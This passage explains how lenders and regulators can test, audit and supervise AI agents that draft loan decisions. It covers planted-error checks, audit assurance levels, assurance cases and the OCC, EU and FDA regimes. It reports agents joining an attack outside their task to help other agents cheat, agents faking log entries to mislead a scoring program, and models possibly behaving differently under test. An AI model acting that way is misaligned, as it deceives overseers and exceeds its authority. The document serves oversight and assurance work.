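The lender can copy old files, plant an error in the agent's draft for each, and mix two of these files into each day's work, while blocking any decision on them from going out. After ten weeks it will have about 100 results. If underwriters caught 60 of the errors, the true share they catch is probably between 50% and 69%. The lender would need to break the results down by kind of error to see whether underwriters miss some kinds much more often than others.

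Planting errors may also raise the share of errors that reviewers catch, because it makes errors more common. With an agent that is wrong once in 500 drafts, two planted errors a day make errors about seven times as common. The share caught could fall if the lender stopped planting errors, so the lender should treat them as a permanent part of the review.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* suggests comparing people who work alone with people who see the AI's prediction, either with or without linked evidence. The comparison would measure how long people take, how often they correct the AI and how severe the remaining errors are. The lender could assign past files to these groups at random. If underwriters who see the agent's draft make more serious errors than underwriters who work alone, the review is not making up for the agent's mistakes. In the meantime, decision times can serve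 as a warning, since an underwriter who approves a 30-page file in 20 seconds has not read it.

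## Outside audits and written safety arguments

The lender has so far tested its own agent and measured its own underwriters, and it has reason to hope for good results because it wants to save staff time. An outside auditor has less at stake. But "audit" can mean several kinds of work, and an institution may pay for one kind while believing it has bought another.

### What auditors do

A compliance audit checks whether an organisation follows the law or its own procedures. The auditor needs the written rules, the records and interviews with staff. At the lender, a compliance auditor could confirm that an underwriter signed each of last year's 40,000 decisions without learning whether the decisions were right.

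An independent tester examines the system itself. The tester needs a working copy of the agent, with the same model, prompts and permissions as in live use, and test cases that the supplier has never seen. The result is evidence of how often that version fails on similar cases. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some new models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that these tests have exposed safety problems that developers then addressed.

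An incident investigation reconstructs a failure. The investigator needs complete, unaltered logs and access to people who can explain them. The investigation can establish what an agent did and sometimes why, but not how often the agent fails.

### A hiring law that was hard to enforce

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the requirements. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and compares the groups using "impact ratios". If a tool shortlists 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

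This audit is narrow because a good result does not show that a tool picks suitable candidates. A tool that shortlisted people at random would also have ratios close to 1.

The New York State Comptroller examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and called the enforcement "ineffective". The responsible city department had found one problem in 32 posted bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. When the staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department, so a lack of complaints was poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. According to DLA Piper, the department had neither used its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

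A more careful review of the 32 audits would still have missed employers that posted none. According to a newsletter from the Comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The city's rules also leave room for argument about which tools the law covers, and an employer that decides its tool is not covered posts no audit. A tool counts only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other judgements.

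The city has a similar weakness in its own use of AI, because it relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. City & State (2026) reports that a later state audit covered this reliance. The lender's auditor could avoid the problem by listing agents from payment records and system logins before asking managers what they use.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed, where appropriate, to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools, which would let it see some of the audited systems.

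### Four levels of assurance

How much an auditor can conclude depends largely on what the company lets them see. Brundage leads AVERI, a research institute that promotes independent auditing of advanced AI. He and his co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that develop the most capable models. They define black-box access as sending a system inputs and reading its outputs, and white-box access as seeing everything inside it. Gray-box access lies between the two.

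| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of one system, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Gray-box access, samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
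| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, with authority to examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of |

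An auditor at AAL-1 takes most of the company's statements on trust. The auditor might typically conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model is the one customers receive. Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon but do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet.

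They argue for wider access mainly because an auditor can examine one part of a company correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the whole. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so an AAL-1 audit of OpenAI's public product could have missed that model.

The proposal has weaknesses as a guide for buyers. Its cost estimates are very uncertain, as its authors acknowledge. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and would gain from more demand for audits. An assurance level describes how thorough an audit was, so a company could receive a high level even if the audit found that its safeguards were poor.

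Legislators have begun to require audits of this kind. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of large AI developers from 2028, and California has provided for a registry of auditors. Buyers will still need to ask how much access each auditor had. For now, they depend heavily on what developers choose to publish. The AI Agent Index, a public survey of deployed agents, has found that most developers disclose little about safety testing.

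### Why a developer's audit is not enough for a lender

Brundage and colleagues leave out companies that only deploy other companies' models, and they recommend separate assessments for high-risk uses. An auditor examining the developer will not have seen the lender's payslips, prompts or permissions, and cannot know how many errors the lender's underwriters catch. A hospital that uses the same model to summarise patient records would face different failures.

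They also argue that an audit of a company that builds on a model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. This requirement seems too strict for some claims. The lender doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model to show that its agent has no login to the payment system. The argument is much more convincing for claims about behaviour. A model might act differently when it recognises a test, and the lender has no access to the training records or internal versions that could help an auditor investigate this.

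Either kind of audit can go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to include the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them changes. They suggest reviewing things that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year, doing a new review after each release or serious incident, and monitoring the system's behaviour continuously.

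### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much investigators can learn from logs and how much that depends on the company holding them. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

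OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This search could have missed agents that used the unauthorised message board without showing those signs. After the investigators pointed out the set's limits, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents whose records mentioned the board, including some from the first set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the action that had produced it. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

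The lender's auditor could copy this check by choosing 100 letters that applicants received and looking for the log entry for each one. If ten letters had no entry, the auditor would know that the log was incomplete before drawing any conclusion from it.

The transcripts included the agents' written reasoning, which no one could have inferred from the damage at Hugging Face. Agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected it to help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help other agents.

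The logs also contained false entries. The agents believed a scoring program would read their transcripts, so some found a way to make the record show one command while a different one ran. In one trial, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". METR found faked commands in about 7% of the transcripts. All were small, obvious experiments, but more skilful faking would have been harder to find. An auditor who relies on an agent's log therefore has to check first whether the agent could have changed it.

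Several things stayed out of the investigators' reach:

- **The main model.** They could not run it, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it.
- **OpenAI's systems.** They could ask for data but could not search the company's infrastructure themselves.
- **Causes and remedies.** The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI's planned changes would prevent another attack.
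- **Final control of the text.** OpenAI could remove non-public information. The investigators stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. They also found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no case of it lying but were not confident they would have detected one.

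METR depends on companies' willingness to invite it in. It is unusually open about this pressure, acknowledging that it affected some drafting and redaction choices, but it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted editorial independence and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes.

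The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself has called for deeper investigations, which could take weeks or months. These would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. A bank deciding whether to keep using a model after an incident would most need those answers, and the six-day investigation was not designed to provide them.

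### An assurance case for the lender's agent

Audits and tests produce separate pieces of evidence, and someone has to explain why the evidence as a whole justifies a particular use. An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call an assurance case about safety a safety case.

Pan and colleagues call their version a reliability case and advise institutions to write one before giving a system more autonomy. Its headings are the intended function, the operating conditions, the definition of failure, the measures, the tests and data, the monitoring, and the limits of the evidence. They fill in these headings for the self-driving car records and think the same headings suit agents, provided that the agents' logs record exposure as well as failures.

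The lender begins with the top claim, which has to name the use and the level of failure it will accept:

*For salaried applicants who submit payslips in English, the agent may draft loan decisions for an underwriter to sign. No more than one application in 2,000 will receive a seriously wrong decision, and the agent cannot move money or write to anyone except the applicant.*

It then divides this into smaller claims that it can test separately.

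| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| No more than one draft in 1,000 contains a serious error | The agent handled 2,995 past applications without one, judged against fresh decisions by two underwriters |
| Underwriters catch at least half of serious errors | They caught 60 of 100 planted errors |
| The agent cannot move money or write to third parties | Staff logged in with the agent's credentials, and every forbidden action they tried failed |
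| The lender will notice if the agent gets much worse | Underwriters recheck 300 randomly chosen drafts each month |

The lender then has to show that the sub-claims together establish the top claim. If at most one draft in 1,000 contains a serious error and underwriters catch at least half of these, at most one application in 2,000 receives a wrong decision. The statistical limit on draft errors is too low up to 5% of the time, and the limit on the share caught is too high about 2.5% of the time, so the lender can claim at least 92.5% confidence in the combined figure. To claim 95%, it needs more trials.

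The lender also records what the evidence does not cover:

- The planted errors may have been easier to spot than real ones.
- The past files contained no documents with hidden instructions, so the trial says nothing about fraudsters who use them.
- Staff tested only the forbidden actions that they thought of.
- A monthly check of 300 drafts has a 95% chance of finding a serious error if one draft in 100 contains one, but only a 45% chance if the rate is one in 500.
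- Nobody has yet compared the agent's refusals across groups of applicants, so the case does not support a claim that the agent treats them fairly.

For each gap, somebody has to decide whether to run another test, restrict the agent or accept the risk, and sign that decision. The lender could close part of the second gap by testing documents with planted instructions. It should not start using the agent until it has dealt with the last gap, because the top claim could be true even if most of the wrong refusals went to one group.

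Finally, the case states when it expires. A new model, prompt or tool always calls for requalification, and the lender would add to that list new income rules, a new payslip format from a large employer, and any serious error found in the monthly check. The lender could also set a limit of 12 months in case a change goes unnoticed. When the case expires, the agent goes back to collecting documents and the underwriters write the decisions until the lender requalifies the agent. The supplier has to give notice of every model update, or the lender could keep relying on an expired case.

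### Arguments for a conclusion already reached

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan despite having a safety case, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades. They treated the work largely as documenting that assumption.

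The same thing could happen at the lender without anyone lying. Suppose a manager has already promised savings from the agent and asks staff to write the case. They include the trial of 2,995 clean applications and leave out an earlier trial in which the agent failed. They plant errors that they know underwriters can spot. The finished case would give evidence for every claim, and a reader could not tell from it what was missing.

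One way to make selective reporting harder is to record the counter-arguments. Before testing each sub-claim, the lender would write down the best reason to think it false and the result that would lead the lender to reject it. The lender would also list every trial, including abandoned ones. Staff who want the agent approved could still choose weak objections.

The lender therefore also needs a challenger who did not write the case and has the power to reject it. Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but that this is not enough, because an auditor who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to please the client. Letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. The lender's board could reduce the pressure to please by appointing the challenger for a fixed term, without involving the managers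 who want to use the agent.

The challenger should also choose some of the tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and run tests that the company cannot watch or influence. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. These recommendations rest mainly on experience in other industries, and their effect on the reliability of AI agents has not yet been measured.

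The lender's challenger might plant 100 errors of a kind the staff had not considered, such as a missing page in a tax document. If the underwriters caught only 30, the true share they catch could be as low as 22%, and the evidence would support a limit of about one seriously wrong decision in 1,300 applications. The top claim of one in 2,000 would fail, so the lender would have to improve its review or accept a higher rate of harm before the agent drafted a live decision.

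## What regulators ask institutions to show

The lender chose its own limit of one seriously wrong decision in 2,000 applications. If it is a US national bank, its supervisor, the OCC, would not have given it a limit. Federal agencies' April 2026 guidance on statistical models excludes AI agents, and the OCC's November framework covers them but creates no new requirements.

### The April 2026 guidance on models

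The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) are the federal agencies that supervise American banks. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank makes bad decisions because a statistical model is wrong or misused. All three agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell compares the two versions in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

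| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| How often to validate a model | At least once a year | No set frequency |
| Models bought from a supplier | Obtain evidence of how the supplier developed the model, validate it independently and plan for disruption | Understand the model, monitor it and compare its outputs with what happened |
| Role of the board | Approve policies and review them every year | Clear roles and accountability |
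| Banks covered | No size threshold from the OCC or the Federal Reserve | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| If a bank does not follow it | Unclear | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued as Bulletin 2026-13 and also known as the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. The guidance excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. It also excludes generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

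The guidance covers the lender's model for estimating each applicant's chance of default, but not the agent that reads the payslips and supplies the income figure. The lender could validate the scoring model thoroughly and still refuse good applicants because the agent supplied the wrong income. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* does advise banks to consider how models depend on one another and on shared data, which is a good reason to test the agent and the scoring model together.

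Agents are still subject to supervision. Sullivan & Cromwell explain that a bank should apply its general risk management to any tool the guidance leaves out. According to a footnote, supervisors may act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. In April the agencies said they planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

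### The OCC's November framework

On 4 November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners, the officials who inspect banks. The name follows an executive order issued that autumn and does not mean that banks are using AI more intelligent than people. The OCC applies the term to everything that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, as well as to the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The OCC also discloses that AI helped prepare the framework and that a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

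The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. The OCC groups 16 topics into six pillars. The last column below gives evidence the imaginary lender could offer under each pillar. These examples are not the OCC's.

| Pillar | What it covers | What the lender could show |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the agent may take | A list of permitted actions and the result of testing each limit |
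| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | A written definition of serious failure |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | A record of staff trying forbidden actions with the agent's credentials and failing |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it | A named manager, and the share of planted errors that underwriters catch |
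| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and repairs a failure while its work continues | A drill in which underwriters prepare a day's files without the agent |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Monthly rechecks and the challenger's report |

### Risk factors and tiers

To judge how risky a use is, an examiner can consider seven factors, which Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists:

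- how much depends on the decision
- whether the bank can reverse it
- the effect on customers or on the bank's finances
- the agent's autonomy
- the sensitivity of the data
- whether the bank can explain the output
- the system's provenance, meaning who built and runs it

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds the scope of the agent's permissions and its dependence on other systems.

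The framework illustrates how these factors combine with four tiers. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reproduces them with the OCC's examples.

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly and with at least partial autonomy; hard or impossible to reverse; large effect on customers or finances | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions, release of payments held for suspected fraud |
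| 2, high | Acts directly or carries great weight in a decision; a person monitors it | AI-assisted underwriting, messages that an agent sends to customers, handling of money-laundering alerts |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible; limited sensitive data | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos, research |
| 4, low | Takes no direct action and has no access to customer or financial data; a person controls it fully | General staff questions, ordinary help with writing code |

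The lender's agent currently makes recommendations, so it resembles AI-assisted underwriting, which the OCC puts in tier 2. If it decided alone, it would move to tier 1. Limiting it to collecting documents would not necessarily move it to tier 3, because payslips are sensitive and the agent writes to applicants. Its current role doesn't fit neatly into tier 2 either, because an underwriter approves each of its drafts, which is a tier 3 feature.

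Steptoe points out that changing an agent's authority or access can alter its risk even if the model stays the same. If the lender gave its agent a login to the payment system, it would have to reconsider the agent's tier that day. The OCC likewise puts a coding assistant in tier 4 for general use but in tier 2 when it helps to change internal code or access to data.

Greenberg Traurig notes that the framework has no mandatory scoring formula and attaches no fixed controls to any tier, so a lender that knows its agent's tier must still decide which controls to apply. Two banks could both put their underwriting agents in tier 2, but one might test its agent on 300 files and the other on 30,000.

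### Boundaries that a bank can test

According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the OCC suggests that when banks describe an agent's purpose, they state its limits "in terms that can be tested rather than as a general capability description". A bank may also record which actions the agent can take alone, which need approval, and when it must stop or hand the case to a person.

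A lender could describe its agent's behavior with a testable rule, such as "If two documents give annual incomes that differ by more than 10%, the agent stops and hands the file to an underwriter." Nobody can test a description like "The agent assesses income carefully." To test the rule, the lender could prepare 299 files with such a difference. If the agent handed over all of them, the lender could claim with 95% confidence that the agent would miss fewer than one in 100 similar files.

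The OCC adds that a bank may treat any activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable". Under that approach, an agent that emailed an applicant's employer would have failed even if it got her income right. Crowell & Moring advise banks to consider whether they can compare an agent's activity log with its list of permitted actions.

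If a supplier operates the agent, the contract also has to state the agent's limits. Mayer Brown give the example of a customer service agent that may answer questions about accounts but may not waive fees or issue refunds. They recommend a formal change process for any increase in an agent's access or autonomy. For higher-risk uses, they suggest that a supplier could owe compensation only for material breaches but would still have to report every action outside the agent's authority. This would suit the lender, which needs to know about harmless breaches because later ones may do harm.

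### Review, testing and change

The framework distinguishes approval before an action from monitoring with the power to intervene. The OCC warns against reducing the reviewer's role to "a nominal click". Greenberg Traurig adds that a reviewer may need the expertise, information, time and authority to reject the agent's work, and that large volumes of approvals can weaken the review. These concerns are consistent with the experiments on human review, in which people often approved faulty work. The law firms' summaries include no minimum share of errors that reviewers should catch.

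For testing, Greenberg Traurig list attacks by specialists trying to make the system fail, subjective assessment, and using one language model to judge another. The last needs care because automated judges in earlier experiments passed many runs that experts considered failures. Steptoe report the OCC's view that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary between runs or if updates to the model or prompts change its behaviour. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may reassess each use after a material change and monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

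Suppliers can make such changes without the bank noticing. A supplier may also build its product on a model from another company, with which the bank has no contract. Greenberg Traurig explains that the bank generally remains accountable for such a tool. The supplier therefore has to tell the bank about the model developer's changes as well as its own.

The OCC also expects examiners to consider how a bank repairs the harm after a failure. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes three steps: finding everyone affected, assessing the harm to each person and having someone independently verify that the work is complete. If 2% of the lender's applicants are paid fortnightly and the agent misread their payslips for six months, the lender would need to review about 400 applications again.

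### What examiners can enforce

The OCC does not expect banks to use its supervisory framework to assess themselves, and it tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. In *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), Jones Day nevertheless expects the framework to preview how examiners will apply existing standards. The wording is mostly permissive. Mayer Brown notes that it describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

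An examiner's main formal warning is a "matter requiring attention", which tells a bank to correct a problem. The OCC and the FDIC narrowed the grounds for these warnings in rules that took effect on 2 November 2026, two days before the OCC issued the framework. Crowell & Moring explain that a warning now requires an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets the rules' criteria for material financial risk. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reports that the rules also limit how far examiners can look back. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes a shift in attention away from process and documentation.

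This could make weak testing hard to challenge. Suppose the lender had never measured how many errors its underwriters catch. An examiner could raise the matter informally, but a missing measurement is not in itself a violation of law. A material financial risk would also be hard to show if most of the errors were wrong refusals, because applicants bear most of that harm. The examiner would have much stronger grounds after finding a violation, such as a group of refusals that broke fair-lending law. Financial risk can justify a warning before any loss occurs, so the lender would be more likely to receive one if its agent approved too many bad loans.

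Other laws apply to agents as they do to staff. An agent that quotes a customer the wrong fee or interest rate could expose the bank to a claim for unfair or deceptive conduct. Crowell & Moring also discuss Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, which may limit the effect of contract terms that treat everything a customer's agent does as authorised. Under that rule, giving an agent access does not by itself settle whether the customer authorised a disputed payment.

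### What supervisors have been asking

Supervisors had begun to question banks about agents before the framework appeared. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), which carries a Reuters report of 13 October, describes written and spoken inquiries from the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC to banks of all sizes. According to unnamed sources, the agencies asked:

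- what limits banks place on agents, and what stops an agent from exceeding them
- how banks monitor and approve agents' actions
- whether banks can trace and audit an agent's decisions
- whether people remain involved in key decisions
- how a bank can shut an agent down

The sources said the agencies were still gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do. Most of the reported questions were about control over agents, and others were about Chinese-developed technology and the use of agents in cyber defence. None were about how often an agent makes a wrong decision, so a bank could answer them well without knowing its agent's error rate.

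European supervisors focused on recovery from cyberattacks. The European Central Bank gave lenders until the end of October to plan for attacks that use AI. One source said euro-area banks also had to map their use of AI and make sure they could shut systems down and restart them in a controlled way.

In late 2026 the FDIC opened a 45-day public comment period on its examinations of banks' information technology. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the agency named agentic AI among the technologies changing the risks. The FDIC wants to know how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from properly controlled experiments, and says it does not want to deter banks from trying new tools. Running an agent on real files in shadow mode, where its output has no effect, would be an obvious example of a controlled experiment. However, the request covers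 technology examinations and would not set standards for credit decisions.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders already have a duty that an agent can easily breach. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an application to tell the applicant the specific principal reasons or that she can ask for them. It is not enough to tell her only that she did not meet the lender's internal standards or that her credit score was too low. The OCC's framework connects this duty with its explainability factor, which Legal 500 describes as whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for these notices.

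The reason an agent writes may not be the real one, so the lender has to test it. Suppose the agent drafts a refusal citing low income. The lender can copy the file, raise the income well above the lender's minimum, and run the agent several times. If the agent still refuses every time, low income cannot be the whole explanation. If repeated runs of the original file all end in refusal but give different reasons, the lender doesn't know which one to put in the refusal letter.

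This test does not prove that a reason is right. An agent could respond to a higher income and still misread the debts in the same file. The lender also has to check its underwriters, because the letter must give the lender's actual reasons for the decision. An underwriter who refuses a loan because of a missed payment cannot leave the agent's sentence about income in the letter.

### Three other regimes

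The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is much more prescriptive. It classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. The duties for such systems apply from December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2028. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must manage the system's risks throughout its life and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and security. The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it, understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias.

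The Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that the providers have defined in advance. The thresholds must suit the system's purpose, but the Act does not set their values. Providers of credit-scoring systems carry out the required assessment themselves, without an outside body. They must repeat it after a substantial modification, but changes they planned and assessed at the start do not count as one.

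American rules for medical devices deal with changes in more detail. These rules may cover software that diagnoses a disease, but not an agent that only books appointments. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before they go on sale, and a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs another review. Since 2022, the law has let manufacturers seek approval for a "predetermined change control plan". Under FDA guidance, a manufacturer should describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their risks and benefits. A manufacturer that follows its approved plan can make those changes without a new application.

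A lender could borrow this idea even though the FDA does not supervise lenders. Before its supplier replaces the model, the lender could commit to the test files, the number of serious failures it would accept and the steps for returning to the old version. Staff eager to use the new model would then find it harder to relax the standard after seeing the results.

Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, governs federal agencies' own use of AI. It requires stricter practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff and provide human oversight. People affected should have a way to appeal. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants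 a waiver. The definition leaves room for argument, as New York's hiring law does, because an agency might claim that an agent's draft is only one of several things its staff consider.

| | Who tests | Acceptable failure rate | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC framework | The bank, with more independent checks where the consequences are greater | None set | The bank may reassess after a material change |
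| EU AI Act, credit scoring | The provider | The provider sets thresholds in advance | New assessment after a substantial modification |
| US medical devices | The manufacturer, with FDA review for many devices | Depends on the device and its evidence | Changes within an agreed plan can go ahead; others may need review |
| M-25-21 | The agency | None set | The agency continues to monitor the system |

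Under all these regimes, an institution or supplier should define the system's use, test it before people depend on it, ensure that a person can intervene, and keep monitoring it. None sets a numerical failure rate that all agents must meet. The regimes differ most in who can reject weak evidence. The FDA can refuse to let a device onto the market, whereas an OCC examiner must find a violation of law or a material financial risk before issuing a formal warning.

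### The case for flexible guidance and the case against it

The agencies mainly argue that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. The OCC calls its framework a "living document" and expects to update it regularly. The OCC (2026) said in its announcement of the April guidance that it wanted to reduce unnecessary burden and base examinations on risk. Practices that suit one bank may also be wrong for another. Under a fixed limit of one failure in 1,000, a bank that uses an agent to sort internal memos would need the same evidence as one that uses it to refuse loans. To avoid this, the regulator would have to write a separate limit for every use.

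The objection to this flexibility is that it leaves banks to decide how much evidence is enough. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece on the April guidance, argues that bankers have to resolve many concerns about agents on their own. It cites a report that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps. The growth figure is only weak evidence about banks, since it covers lawsuits of all kinds and probably starts from a small number. The OCC's later framework answers some of the complaint but still doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

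FedScoop reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren urged all three agencies to withdraw the curbs on examiners, arguing that they would leave banks more vulnerable to cyberattacks. Her argument also applies to unreliable agents. Guidance that relies on examiners' judgement works only if examiners can act on what they find, and the new limits on warnings make that harder. Competition adds to the problem, because a bank that spends months testing its agent may lose business to one that doesn't.

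Detailed rules can fail too. New York City had a precise requirement for bias audits, but weak enforcement let many apparent problems pass. The EU's approach to thresholds seems a reasonable compromise, because it makes a provider commit to a number before testing but lets the number vary with the use. But a provider could choose a lenient threshold and assess itself against it. An American supervisor could avoid that by asking each bank for its chosen failure rate, the number of trials behind it and the share of errors that its reviewers catch, and then comparing the answers across banks. Each bank would still choose its own failure rate, but it could no longer use a well-written policy to conceal that it had never measured one.

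## Deciding whether an agent may support a regulated decision

A lender can set a sounder limit on an agent's failures by starting from the harm they would cause. Before looking at any results, it decides what the agent may do, which failures are serious and how many it can tolerate. It then works out which role the evidence supports. A lender that chose its own limit after seeing the results could relax it until the evidence fit, and the limit would no longer protect applicants.

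### Permitted use and serious failure

The lender first describes the use in terms that it can test:

*For salaried applicants who submit payslips in English, the agent may collect documents, calculate annual income and draft an approval or refusal with reasons. It may write only to the applicant. If two documents give incomes that differ by more than 10%, it hands the file to an underwriter.*

An ordinary program can read the employment box on the application form and send self-employed applicants to staff, so the agent never has to judge whether a case is within its remit. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that all 40,000 applications a year are within its remit.

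A new use needs a new description, even if the agent stays the same. Mayer Brown reports that, in the OCC's view, a use approved for internal research may need more review before it affects customers or decisions. If the lender's marketing staff used the agent's income figures to choose who receives a credit card offer, the evidence from loan applications would not cover that use.

The lender then defines its serious failures:

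- **Wrongful refusal.** Two underwriters, working separately from the applicant's original documents, agree that the lender's rules required an approval.
- **Wrongful approval.** They agree that the rules required a refusal.
- **Disclosure.** The agent sends an applicant's information to anyone else.
- **False reason.** A refusal letter gives a reason that did not lead to the decision.

The first two definitions refer to the lender's rules and not to repayment, because underwriters can check the rules within days.

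### A limit based on harm and volume

A wrongly refused applicant may lose a house purchase or have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. Suppose the board of a lender with 40,000 applications a year decides to tolerate no more than one wrongful refusal in 1,000 applications, or 40 a year. If the lender refuses 30% of applicants, 40 wrongful refusals would be one in 300 of all refusals, so the board has to specify whether its limit is a share of applications or of refusals. A bank with 4 million applications a year would wrongly refuse 4,000 people at the same rate, and its board might want a stricter limit.

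The board should not set the limit by weighing wrongful refusals against the staff time the agent saves, because the lender keeps the savings while the applicants bear the harm.

Each type of serious failure needs its own limit, and some limits are too strict to test. If the board would accept one disclosure every ten years, the limit is one in 400,000 applications, and the lender would need about 30 years of applications without a disclosure to show that the agent meets it. The lender therefore has to meet this limit by technical means, such as a mail program that sends the agent's letters only to the address on the application. Staff can test the mail program by trying to get around it.

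### The worked calculation

By the zero-failure formula, the lender needs 2,995 cases without a wrongful refusal to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. If it detects every error, it can collect them in about 27 days in shadow mode, where underwriters decide each application as usual without seeing the agent's draft. The main extra work is a second independent reading of each file, which takes about 500 hours in total at ten minutes per file.

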